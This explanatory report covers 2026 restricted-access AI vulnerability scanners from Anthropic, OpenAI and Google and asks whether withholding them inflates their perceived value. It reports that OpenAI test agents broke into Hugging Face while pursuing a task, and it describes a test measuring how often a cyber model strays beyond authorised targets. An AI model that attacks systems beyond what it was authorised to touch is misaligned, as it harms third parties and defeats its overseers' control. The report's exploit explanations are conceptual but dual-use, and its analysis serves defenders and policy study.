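# Restricted-access AI vulnerability scanners: how withholding a tool affects its perceived capability and value

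## What are restricted-access AI vulnerability scanners, and who can use them?

An AI vulnerability scanner is an AI model, with its surrounding software, used to search code or running systems for security flaws. In 2026 the AI developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each offered such a tool only to users they had selected or vetted, an arrangement known as restricted access or gating. The best-known case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and shared with about fifty organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing. People outside the programme could only read about what the model had done.

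Outsiders therefore have to judge a tool on the word of its maker and the maker's chosen partners. People also sometimes value a thing more because they cannot have it. Whether withholding these tools made them look more capable or more valuable than they are depends partly on psychology and partly on what the tools can do.

### A buffer overflow and the terms that go with it

Suppose a program sets aside 64 bytes of memory for a user's name, but the programmer forgot to check the name's length. If someone types 200 characters, the first 64 fill the space and the other 136 overwrite whatever is stored next to it. This is called a buffer overflow. The missing check is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that someone could use to make the software do what its owners do not permit.

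If the 200 characters are random, the program will probably crash. But the neighbouring memory may hold the address of the next instruction to run, and an attacker who works out which characters land there can replace that address with their own. The program then runs the attacker's instructions. An *exploit* is input that does this, or code that produces such input.

A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not know about, so called because they have had zero days to fix it. Some writers use the term only for flaws that attackers are already exploiting when the flaws become public. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), uses the broader sense. Once a flaw becomes public, it usually gets an entry in the *CVE* catalogue, a shared list that gives each vulnerability a standard identifier, such as CVE-2026-15903.

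It also gets a *severity rating*, usually a number from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, where 7 and above is high and 9 and above is critical. The rating depends on the circumstances as much as on the bug. The overflow above would score near the top if anyone on the internet could enter a name without logging in, and much lower if only an administrator at the machine could. A finder's rating is therefore provisional, and the software's maintainers may disagree with it.

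Now suppose that another part of the program already cuts every name to 32 characters. The code still lacks a length check, but no long name can reach it. A report calling this a vulnerability would be a *false positive*, and somebody would have to spend time finding that out.

### How an AI scanner works

A fuzzer, the standard older tool for finding bugs automatically, feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and waits for a crash. An AI scanner reads the code, roughly as a human researcher would, and uses what it has read to decide what to try. Such scanners predate Mythos Preview. In October 2025, Popa and Flynn (2025), introducing Google's code-repair agent CodeMender, credited the company's earlier AI-based efforts with finding new zero-days in well-tested software.

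A large program runs to millions of lines, so the *scaffold*, the software that directs the model, first chooses which code the model reads. It also gives the model tools and checks its findings. Code that handles input from strangers, such as a login form or a video decoder, is a natural place to start. The model reads the chosen code and proposes a hypothesis. For example, it might suspect that the name field has no length check, so a long name will overwrite the memory beside it. To test this, the model builds the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a crash does no harm, and enters a 200-character name. A crash in the predicted place confirms the flaw, and a working exploit also shows what an attacker would gain. If nothing happens, the model revises the hypothesis or drops it. Finally, it writes a report that gives the flaw's location and cause, the input that triggers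 it, and often a patch.

The commercial products follow the same outline. OpenAI's *Daybreak*, the page for its cyber defence programme, describes a loop of mapping the code, scanning it, reproducing and confirming each suspected flaw, finding the code's owner, then patching and verifying. Each pass reads a shared file of context and adds to it, so later passes don't have to start over.

The confirming step greatly reduces false positives. A model that only reads code can produce plausible reports indefinitely, and a person has to spend time reading each one. When a company announces that its model found a certain number of vulnerabilities, the result also depended on the scaffold, the computing budget and usually some people who checked the findings.

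### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A scanner may be able to find a vulnerability but not exploit it. Modern software has layers of defence meant to stop attackers from exploiting memory errors, so a scanner may find a missing length check in minutes and still have no way past them.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes CVE-2026-15903, a high-severity flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. V8's compiler wrongly skipped a safety check when converting values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could become an unexpectedly large number. If a program used that number as a position in a list, V8 might treat the position as valid and skip its usual check. An attacker could then read or overwrite memory belonging to other objects, much as in a buffer overflow. V8 isolates its memory in a sandbox, and escaping it would generally require a second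 vulnerability, which OpenAI's model GPT-5.6-Cyber also found.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6-Cyber show that a model can improve at exploiting vulnerabilities without improving at finding and reporting them. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model it came from, on ExploitGym, which provides a known vulnerability and asks for a working exploit. It did worse than Sol on a test of finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributed to shorter and less detailed reports. Sol also did better on ExploitBench, a harder exploitation test that leaves more of V8's defences switched on, under the standard limit of 300 turns. A claim that one model is "better at cyber" than another is therefore unclear unless it specifies the task.

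### Why the public evidence comes late

Researchers who find a serious flaw in other people's software normally follow *coordinated disclosure*, which means telling the developers privately and giving them time to fix it, customarily about 90 days, before publishing the details. The delay protects users from attackers, who would also read the report, but it keeps the best evidence about a new scanner private during the months when people are forming their opinions of it. If Anthropic had reported a flaw on the day it launched Glasswing, a 90-day deadline would have expired on 6 July.

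Anthropic dealt with the gap in part by publishing a *hash commitment* for many of its unfixed findings. This is a short fingerprint computed from a hidden document. When the document finally appears, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and see that the text existed on the earlier date and has not changed since. It cannot show, before then, that the flaw described is real or serious. (Anthropic also promised at launch to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. That was a promise about the programme and set no deadline for disclosing any particular flaw.)

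Other developers' announcements also omit details. In August OpenAI reported over 400 vulnerabilities in "a popular operating system kernel" but did not name the kernel because the fixes were still under way. In Constellation Research's *Google Cloud launches AI cybersecurity agent CodeMender*, an industry speaker named Viernickel said that discovery takes minutes to days, while writing, testing and approving a patch takes 20 to 70 days. At the start of November, OpenAI's Daybreak page listed running totals for open-source projects of 1,885 issues, 661 patches and 458 patches that maintainers had accepted. Counting issues can give a quite different impression of a tool than counting accepted patches, even though both counts may be accurate.

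### Forms of access

Developers restrict access to their models to different degrees. The strictest option is to keep a model *internal*, so that nobody outside the company can use it. OpenAI did this for a time with its model Astra. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that the company was delaying the release because Astra had reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing. The next strictest is to limit access to *selected partners*, whom the developer picks, as in Glasswing. A scheme for *vetted applicants* lets anyone apply and admits those who pass published checks. Under *general release with some uses blocked*, any customer can use the model, but a safety classifier, a separate AI system that detects risky requests, stops or reroutes some of them. With *open weights*, the developer publishes the model itself for download.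 The developer cannot recall the copies people have made, and whoever runs the model decides which safeguards to keep.

Developers also differ in what they withhold. Anthropic withheld the Mythos Preview model itself. In many later schemes, the public already has the model or a closely related one, and the developer restricts who may use it for certain work. These schemes tend to allow general users to find vulnerabilities but not exploit them. According to the October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for applicants, anyone may use the company's generally available models to look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, but its classifiers may interrupt attempts to validate an exploit or analyse malware.

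OpenAI tested how often its models would comply with requests for exploit chains, authentication bypasses and other advanced techniques. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, a restricted model that OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%. OpenAI designed the test to measure refusals, so the gap is weak evidence of how skilled the two models are. But a member of the public who watched Sol fail at such a task could easily have mistaken unwillingness for inability and concluded that the restricted model was far more capable.

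### Project Glasswing and Anthropic's reason for it

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic named itself and eleven other organisations as launch partners. The others were Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon's cloud business; the hardware makers NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Partners could scan their own systems and open-source code. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay by the token, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

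Anthropic said it was holding Mythos Preview back because AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It said these capabilities would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely", and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe, so defenders needed to start first. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available, but it eventually wanted users to deploy models of that class at scale. This would require safeguards that "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs", and Anthropic planned to try new safeguards first on an upcoming Claude Opus model that posed less risk.

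The claim that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release implies that it was very capable. In April, only Anthropic and its partners could check whether it was.

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had yet developed the safeguards it needed for a general release. It expected many other companies to have models of the same class within six to twelve months, and thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced tools. In the meantime, it offered the public Claude Security, a code-scanning product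 that runs on its generally available models. It shared the tools it had built to help Glasswing partners find flaws faster only on request, with trusted security teams. So for some months the partners had both tools and a model that others lacked.

ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reported that Anthropic widened access again in August by offering the capabilities of a newer model, Mythos 5, through security vendors, along with a $35 million fund of credits. Until October, Glasswing served the makers of critical software, while a separate verification programme gave vetted security professionals looser safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October, Anthropic replaced these arrangements with a single three-tier scheme, announced in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and moved Glasswing members to the top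 tier. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) launched OSS Scanner, which gives open-source projects free regular scans by its strongest models. Maintainers who sign up get the findings without needing access to the models.

### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI started earlier, launching Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026 alongside its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In April, a week after Glasswing, it let individuals apply by verifying their identity online and began a limited rollout of GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model, to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

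OpenAI named the wider initiative Daybreak in May, according to The Hacker News (2026). In June it had three levels: the ordinary GPT-5.5, the same model with looser safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised attack work such as penetration testing. OpenAI warned applicants that a purchase or contract alone would not guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. Customers could not share their access, though Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported a new partner programme that let approved security vendors build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into the services they sell.

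On 10 August, OpenAI reorganized these arrangements into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders its general-purpose models without the system-level blocks that apply to the public. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained specifically for security work.

GPT-6 Cyber, the fourth of those models, arrived on 5 November. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that it went first to a small number of approved customers because of concern that misuse could make cyberattacks much more powerful. Another worry was that in July, agents in OpenAI's test environments had broken into the AI company Hugging Face while pursuing a task. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets a researcher has authorised, and built a test with deliberately weak systems nearby to see whether it would stray. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches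 GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*, reported that with no safety instructions the model strayed in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor.

Riley also reports a disagreement about how much better the restricted model is. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber beats its underlying general model, Astra, on most cyber tasks. Irregular, an outside security lab, found the two broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps, where GPT-6 Cyber was stronger.

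### Google's programme

Google has sold its scaffold, CodeMender, while mostly withholding a specialised model. When CodeMender entered preview in July 2026, customers could run it on ordinary Gemini models, but only governments and trusted partners could use Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a version tuned for security. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* attributes the restriction to the model's dual-use nature, meaning that it is useful to attackers as well as defenders. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had published no criteria for choosing the partners.

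A more formal scheme, the Fairwind Program, followed on 2 September with more than 650 partners and a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Flynn (2026), a Google vice president, justified it in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* much as Anthropic had justified Glasswing, arguing that early access gives defenders time to harden their systems before attackers get the same capabilities. Flynn added that smaller open-weight models might struggle with complex repairs and leave teams to build their own tooling. This may well be true, but Flynn was writing to launch a Google product.

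Vetted defenders' head start can be short. On 29 October, Google limited its new model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to vetted defenders (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*). By 10 November, twelve days later, paying developers and businesses could use it (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code*). Google's early-access offer to Japanese government agencies, banks and infrastructure operators includes a separate version, Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber (Telecompaper, *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools*).

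### Arrangements in December 2026

Anthropic's current terms are in the December version of its *Cyber Verification Program*. OpenAI's are in its August announcement, together with Riley's account of the November changes. Google DeepMind's are in its *Fairwind Program*.

| Scheme | Who can get in | What it opens up | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and verified individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, validating suspected flaws | No default cap on users; decision in about two days |
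| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development | 75 users; decision in two weeks or more |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test systems such as power grids | The highest-risk offensive testing | 25 users; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | General-purpose models with fewer blocks | Identity checks, monitoring, authorised work only |
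| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved individuals and organisations with advanced needs | Specially trained cyber models | GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers first, then the whole tier |
| Google, Fairwind | Governments, infrastructure operators, security partners | Gemini models for cyber work, with CodeMender | Internal security teams only; background checks; no resale |

All three of Anthropic's tiers include Mythos models from version 5.1 on. An independent bug hunter with a paid personal plan and a passport can apply for a successor to the model that about fifty organisations had in April. Higher tiers have stricter requirements. A penetration-testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access by showing a recent CVE credit or a recognised testing accreditation, while a smaller firm without either needs, among other things, at least two certified testers. Anthropic may reject organisations whose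 main business is not cyber defence or that could be legally forced to hand over the capability, and it is more cautious with those that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It prohibits some uses in every tier, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks.

People outside these schemes still have access to a good deal. Any Google Cloud customer can run CodeMender on public models. Anthropic's Fable line has been publicly available since Claude Fable 5, though with safeguards that Anthropic says block most cyber work. OpenAI has offered $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months to local governments, community banks, open-source maintainers and others who might not otherwise afford it. Access to GPT-6 Cyber was the most restricted, but OpenAI said in November that all Daybreak Red customers would have the model within weeks.

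## Why might people value a tool more when it is withheld?

Suppose a developer offers a scanner only to selected customers, and a security firm would pay $100,000 a year to use it. The scanner would save the firm $60,000 of staff time, which is its *usefulness*. It would also bring in $30,000 of contracts that rivals without the scanner could not compete for. This is its *positional value*, the part of a tool's worth that exists because others lack it. The scanner's *perceived value*, or what the firm believes it is worth, is $100,000, so only the $10,000 above its actual worth of $90,000 is inflation.

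If the developer then opened the scanner to everyone, the $30,000 would disappear, and the firm would be right to pay no more than $60,000, even though the scanner would work as well as before. A drop in a tool's price on general release therefore doesn't show that its early users were fooled.

Most of a tool's value can be positional, meaning that it depends on other people not having the tool. Many companies pay a bounty to the first person who reports a flaw in their software. If only one researcher has a scanner that finds a $10,000 flaw, that researcher collects $10,000. If ten equally quick researchers have it, each can expect about $1,000. By contrast, a hospital scanning its own servers benefits from fixing a flaw no matter who else has the scanner, and it may need the scanner more once attackers have one too. The hospital does lose its head start when access widens.

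### Scarce goods

The psychologist Timothy Brock proposed in 1968 that "any commodity will be valued to the extent that it is unavailable", an idea he called commodity theory. A commodity here is something useful that one person can pass to another and that the person judging it could conceivably own. Access to a restricted scanner fits this definition well enough for a company that might get in, but less well for someone who only reads about the scanner in the news.

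In the best-known test of the theory, *Effects of Supply and Demand on Ratings of Object Value*, Worchel, Lee and Adewole (1975) gave each of 146 female students a glass jar holding either two or ten chocolate chip cookies. For some students the number stayed the same. For others, a second experimenter swapped the jar for another, so that ten cookies became two or two became ten. The second experimenter attributed the swap either to a mix-up or to demand, saying in the latter case that participants next door had eaten more (or fewer) cookies than expected. Each student then tasted a cookie and rated it. The averages below combine students who believed that many more people would take part with those who believed that few would.

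| Cookies in the jar | Wants to eat more (1 = very much, 9 = not at all) | Suggested price per pound |
|---|---|---|
| Fell to two because others ate so many | 2.6 | 66 cents |
| Fell to two by accident | 3.5 | 57 cents |
| Two throughout | 4.2 | 51 cents |
| Ten throughout | 5.6 | 46 cents |
| Rose to ten by accident | 6.5 | 46 cents |
| Rose to ten because others ate so few | 7.0 | 38 cents |

Students who had two cookies throughout the experiment wanted another one more than students who had ten throughout. The five-cent difference in price between those groups could easily have been chance. Scarcity had no effect on how good the students said the cookies tasted. People could likewise want a withheld scanner more without thinking that it finds more flaws.

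Mythos Preview was never on general sale, so it most resembles the jar that held two cookies throughout. If a developer withdrew a model after release, that model would be more like the jar that dropped to two cookies, where the effect was larger. The last two rows suggest that opening up a restricted tool might make people want it less than if it had always been open.

The result may not carry over to restricted AI tools. Most earlier experiments limited who could receive a message, and many of them found no effect. Worchel and colleagues suggested that limiting access might raise a thing's perceived value less than shrinking its supply, because nothing is running out. An AI model doesn't run out either, although the computing power needed to serve it can.

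The researchers also ran a second experiment, with 66 students, to check whether participants had guessed what the researchers wanted. Thirteen had, and their ratings went the opposite way, with the lowest for cookies that had become scarce, though thirteen people are too few to conclude much from. The scarcity effect appeared only when the researchers excluded these students, and even then some of the comparisons were too weak to rule out chance. An effect that depends on such an exclusion is not very secure. People who buy security software for a living have seen exclusivity used as a sales technique, so they may have more in common with the thirteen than with the other students.

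### What the larger body of studies found

In 1991, Lynn pooled the early research and found an average correlation of 0.12 between scarcity and perceived value. Scarcity therefore explained between one and two per cent of the variation in people's ratings.

*Scarcity tactics in marketing* (Barton, Zlatevska and Oppewal, 2022) combined 416 effects from 131 studies, measuring each in standard deviations so that studies with different scales could be compared. Scarcity raised intentions to buy by 0.31 and perceived quality by 0.47. The second figure means that the average person who saw a product as scarce rated its quality higher than about 68% of the people who did not. Scarcity therefore seems able to change what people believe about a product as well as how much they want it, although it did not make the cookies taste better to people.

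The details are less encouraging for anyone who expects a withheld scanner to benefit. Barton and colleagues separated scarcity caused by demand, where other customers have bought most of the stock, from scarcity that the supplier imposes. For products that people buy to get a job done, demand-driven scarcity raised intentions to buy by 0.41. Supplier-imposed scarcity had an effect of -0.02, or essentially nothing. A vulnerability scanner is a tool for getting a job done, and its developer imposes the scarcity. (The -0.02 comes from only ten effects and 943 participants, and a modest effect in either direction would fit the data.)

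However, the same analysis found that supplier-imposed scarcity raised intentions to buy by 0.50 for products that matter a lot to the buyer and by 0.49 for products that other people can see being used. Scanners could fit both descriptions, since choosing one is an important decision and Anthropic named its launch partners publicly. But the products that matter most to consumers tend to be luxuries and treats, so the figure for practical products is probably the better guide. The analysis had too few studies to break down ratings of quality in the same way, though those ratings would be more relevant here than intentions to buy.

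It's also unclear whether the cause of scarcity matters across products in general. Barton and colleagues found no reliable overall difference between scarcity caused by demand and scarcity caused by supply, but *A Meta-Analysis on the Effects of Product Scarcity* reports that people are more likely to buy when demand is excessive than when the seller has restricted supply. Some restrictions also backfire. Steiner, Hoyer and colleagues (2025) found that when limited editions bought for pleasure sold out immediately, customers became less willing to buy from the brand again.

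Barton and colleagues' pooled average may not reflect real behavior well, because only 24 of its effects measured what people actually did and most of the rest came from hypothetical situations. The average may also be too high, because researchers are more likely to publish experiments that worked. But the effects were similar in dissertations (0.35) and peer-reviewed articles (0.31), which is mildly reassuring because students usually have to submit a dissertation whatever the result.

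In *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value*, O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021) repeated 20 scarcity studies, using methods fixed in advance and samples two and a half times as large as the originals. Only four gave statistically significant results, and in six the effect went in the opposite direction. Most of the studies examined how people think when they feel short of money or other resources, rather than how they judge a scarce product.

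Two of the failures did involve scarce products. FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research, lists both in its catalogue of replications. The first original study reported that scarcity makes people concentrate on their favourite items. According to FORRT's *Scarcity Polarizes Preferences*, people in the replication chose an average of 2.92 different vegetables when vegetables were scarce and 2.86 when they were plentiful, which is no real difference. The second original study linked limited-quantity promotions to aggression, but FORRT's *The Dark Side of Scarcity Promotions* records no such effect in the replication. Neither replication tested whether people value a scarce product more, so they don't contradict the main claim of commodity theory. But they are a reason to trust the older, smaller experiments less.

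### Secret information

Because most of the evidence about Mythos Preview was secret too, experiments on secrecy may be more relevant than experiments on cookies.

*The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) tested whether people think information is better because it is secret. In one experiment, participants read two real US government papers from 1995 about whether to stop Belarus from selling fighter jets to Peru. The State Department's paper supported intervening and the National Security Council's opposed it (Roggeveen, 2013, *Want your report to be read and believed?*). The researchers told some participants that the State Department's paper had been classified and the Council's had been public, and told others the reverse. On a scale from 1 to 11, participants rated the quality of the paper they were told was secret at 7.46 on average, and the other at 6.93 (Richey,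 2013, *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?*). Because the labels were switched between groups, this small difference came from the labels and not from the papers' content.

In another experiment, participants read a 1978 memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (Schneier, 2013) quotes the researchers' finding that people who thought the memo had been secret found it more useful, important and accurate than people who thought it had always been public. The first group also thought the officials who relied on it had acted more wisely. A reader who hears that a company is withholding a model because of evidence too dangerous to publish might similarly think better of both the evidence and the decision.

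Dick Heuer, who wrote a well-known book on the psychology of intelligence analysis, commented on Richey's post that nobody had shown it was a mistake to trust secret information more. Secret reports may well be more accurate than public ones on average, in which case someone who knows nothing else about a report does well to trust the secret one. Another reader replied that the secrecy label stops being a good guide if officials put it on too many documents. Similarly, if AI developers withheld only their most capable models, restriction would be a fair sign of capability, but it would become a worse one if they started restricting mediocre models too.

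The participants in these experiments could read the secret document, but the public had only a summary of much of Anthropic's evidence. That situation is closer to *quasi-secrecy*, in which officials reveal selected parts of a secret. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) uses two survey experiments to argue that statements by unnamed officials can raise public support for military action because people infer that the policy is succeeding.

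The reason for secrecy also matters. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, another survey experiment, found that people generally dislike secret negotiations, but mind them less when the government is protecting sensitive information and more when it is trying to avoid criticism at home. A developer that says it is protecting users from attackers is giving the kind of reason people tend to accept, whether or not it is the real one.

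### Does giving up sales make a claim credible?

A developer that withholds a product seems to be losing money, and people may reason that it would only do so if the product were dangerous. The economist Michael Spence showed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that a cost like this can make a claim believable if it is lower for people whose claim is true. Suppose employers pay graduates $20,000 more than other workers, and a degree costs an able student $15,000 in fees and effort but costs a less able student $25,000. Only the able students will find a degree worthwhile, so employers can treat it as evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing.

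Forgone sales don't make withholding a credible sign of a strong scanner, because a developer gives up more by withholding a strong scanner than a weak one. Suppose the strong scanner would earn $100 million and the weak one $20 million, and the publicity from withholding either would be worth $30 million through sales of other products and interest from investors. A developer that cared only about money would sell the strong scanner but withhold the weak one, making $10 million more than it would by selling it.

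That changes if the developer expects a release to do harm. If attacks with the strong scanner would cost its developer $90 million in lawsuits, regulation and lost trust, selling it would net only $10 million, while withholding it would be worth $30 million. The strong scanner's developer would then withhold it, and the weak scanner's developer would still do the same. An outsider who saw only that a company had withheld a scanner could not tell whether it was strong or weak.

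A developer may also give up less revenue by withholding a model than it appears to. Glasswing participants were due to pay for their usage once their credits ran out, so Anthropic was not giving up all its revenue from the model. A developer that lacks the computing power to serve everyone also loses little by turning some customers away.

If a developer gives fifty competent organisations a weak scanner, some of them will notice its flaws, and word may get out. The developer of a strong scanner has much less to fear. Sharing a tool with outsiders who can test it is therefore better evidence of quality than keeping it inside the company, as long as those outsiders are free to say what they found.

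### When buyers should treat silence as bad news

A company with good evidence about its product has reason to publish it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, buyers can infer from a seller's silence that its evidence is unfavorable.

In a simplified market, there are equal numbers of scanners worth $90,000, $60,000 and $30,000 to a buyer. Buyers can't tell them apart, but any seller can publish a trustworthy test result at no cost. If nobody publishes, buyers will pay the average, $60,000. The sellers of the best scanners therefore publish and get $90,000. Buyers now know that a seller who hasn't published has a middling or poor scanner, so they offer the average of $45,000. The sellers of middling scanners then publish too, which leaves only the poor scanners, and buyers offer $30,000 for any scanner without a published result. Economists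 call this process *unravelling*.

The argument that a seller's silence signals bad news depends on buyers being sure that the seller could have disclosed something. A developer whose best evidence is a list of unpatched flaws has a sound reason not to publish it. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling, in which sellers disclose to avoid being taken for worse ones, stops partway when some sellers have nothing they can disclose and buyers can't tell which sellers those are.

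Suppose there are twelve sellers, four at each quality level. Two of the four at each level can't publish because their evidence consists of unpatched flaws. The other sellers of the best and middling scanners publish, while all four sellers of poor scanners stay silent. That leaves eight silent sellers: two with the best scanners, two with middling ones and four with poor ones. Their scanners are worth $52,500 on average, so a careful buyer will offer that much. This is less than the $60,000 that a middling seller gets by publishing, so no seller who can publish has a reason to change their decision.

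The poor scanners now sell for $22,500 more than they are worth, because buyers can't tell which silent sellers have a legitimate reason for silence. The best scanners among the eight with silent sellers sell for $37,500 less than they are worth. Across all eight, the errors cancel out. When some sellers have a legitimate reason for silence, buyers overvalue some withheld tools and undervalue others. They overvalue withheld tools as a group only if they are also too trusting. If buyers ignored the silence and kept paying $60,000, they would overpay by $7,500 on average. If they took silence as a sign of dangerous power and paid $90,000, they would overpay by $37,500 on average.

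Some evidence suggests that people are too trusting when information is withheld from them. Film studios sometimes refuse to show critics a film before it opens, usually because they expect bad reviews. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, studied 1,303 widely released films and found that withholding a film from critics was associated with 10 to 30% higher box office takings in the home market, and with signs that audiences were disappointed. Some filmgoers evidently hadn't asked why there were no reviews. Players in a laboratory game described in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) were also not suspicious enough when others chose to withhold information.

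There is good reason to keep the details of unpatched flaws secret, but it doesn't justify withholding other evidence about a scanner, such as how many of its reports were false positives or how much the search cost.

### Selective reporting and borrowed authority

A developer that runs its scanner on a thousand programs can publish only the five most impressive results. Even if all five are true, readers who don't hear about the other 995 will get the wrong idea of what the scanner usually does. This also happens with products on general sale, but their customers soon post their own results, including the dull ones and the failures. When access is restricted, the only outsiders who know about the failures are the selected partners, who have little reason to publish scans of their own systems, particularly if a scan found something.

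The partners' names can also persuade people. When Microsoft, Apple and JPMorganChase join a programme, outsiders naturally assume that they examined the scanner and were impressed. How much their joining shows depends on what it cost them. Suppose a trial costs a bank $50,000 in staff time and would save it $1 million if the scanner works. The trial is worthwhile if the bank thinks the scanner has a better than 5% chance of working, so an outsider who sees the bank join learns only that its estimate was above 5%. If the bank kept using the scanner at full price after a year of testing, that would be much stronger evidence that it works.

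The eleven partners may not have judged the tool independently. Some may have joined because others were joining, or because they didn't want a competitor to have something they lacked. If so, the number of partners adds little evidence of the tool's value.

A list of famous partners may also make a tool's scarcity look like the result of demand. Barton and colleagues found that, for practical products, scarcity imposed by the supplier had no effect, while signs of demand from other customers had a clear effect. They point out that real cases are often ambiguous, since a product launched in small numbers can also look popular. A scanner that only fifty organisations may use is scarce because its developer restricts access, but if the fifty include some of the world's largest technology companies, it also looks to be in high demand.

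### Buyers who discount what they cannot test

Withholding a tool could also make people value it less than they should. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains how buyers can undervalue good used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price. At that price, owners of good cars would rather keep them, so the cars for sale get worse and buyers offer even less.

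A security team might treat a scanner it can't try in a similar way. It has probably bought products that looked good in a demonstration and then produced thousands of false positives. It may disregard any claim about the scanner until it can run the tool on its own code, and spend its time and budget on a public alternative in the meantime. If the withheld scanner is better, the team undervalues it, as buyers did in the example above when two sellers had excellent scanners but couldn't prove it.

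Some people may overvalue a withheld tool while others undervalue it. An investor and a security engineer who both read that a model is too dangerous to release could reasonably value it quite differently, and averaging their views would hide both errors.

### From students to security buyers

No published experiment appears to have tested whether restricting an AI tool changes what people think it can do. This section therefore relies on evidence from consumer goods, which applies better to some audiences than to others.

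These effects should be weaker for expert buyers than for the people in the studies, because expert buyers know more about the product, often decide in groups, and can ask for a trial before spending much money. Barton and colleagues found that scarcity had about half as much effect on intentions to buy for familiar brands (0.21) as for unfamiliar ones (0.41), which fits the idea that people rely on scarcity when they have little other information. Travers and colleagues apparently chose obscure subjects for a similar reason. Petréa Mitchell, who had read the whole paper, commented on Schneier's post that the researchers expected people to have settled views on familiar subjects.

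Expertise helps less when there is nothing to examine. A specialist who can't run a scanner or see the flaws it found knows which questions to ask, but may be no better able to answer them than anyone else. Many people whose opinions matter, such as journalists, investors and government officials, will never buy these tools. They act on what they read about them, and most are in much the same position as a student reading a memo about fighter jets.

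An experiment could answer much of this question. Researchers could give several hundred security professionals the same account of a scanner's results, telling half that anyone can buy it and half that only vetted organisations can. They could also vary the reason given for the restriction, citing danger to the public to some participants and a shortage of computing power to others. Each participant would estimate how many real flaws the scanner would find in a particular program, and separately say how much they would pay for access. If restriction raised only the amount people would pay, positional value might explain it. If it also raised the number of flaws they expected, the researchers could run the scanner on the program and see which group's estimates were closer.

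## Did withholding Claude Mythos Preview raise its perceived value?

By the end of April 2026, the heads of several of the largest US banks had attended a Treasury briefing about Mythos Preview, Germany's central bank had called on the EU to demand access, and investors had offered to put money into Anthropic at more than twice its February valuation. Presumably few of these people had used the model. But they were reacting to more than the restriction, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April together with its claims about the model's abilities, its warning of danger and its list of well-known partners.

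### Governments and regulators

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met bank chiefs in Washington on launch day to make sure they were preparing for Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). The heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo attended, according to OODA Loop. White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on Fox News and said the bankers were in town that day anyway (as quoted in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026)).

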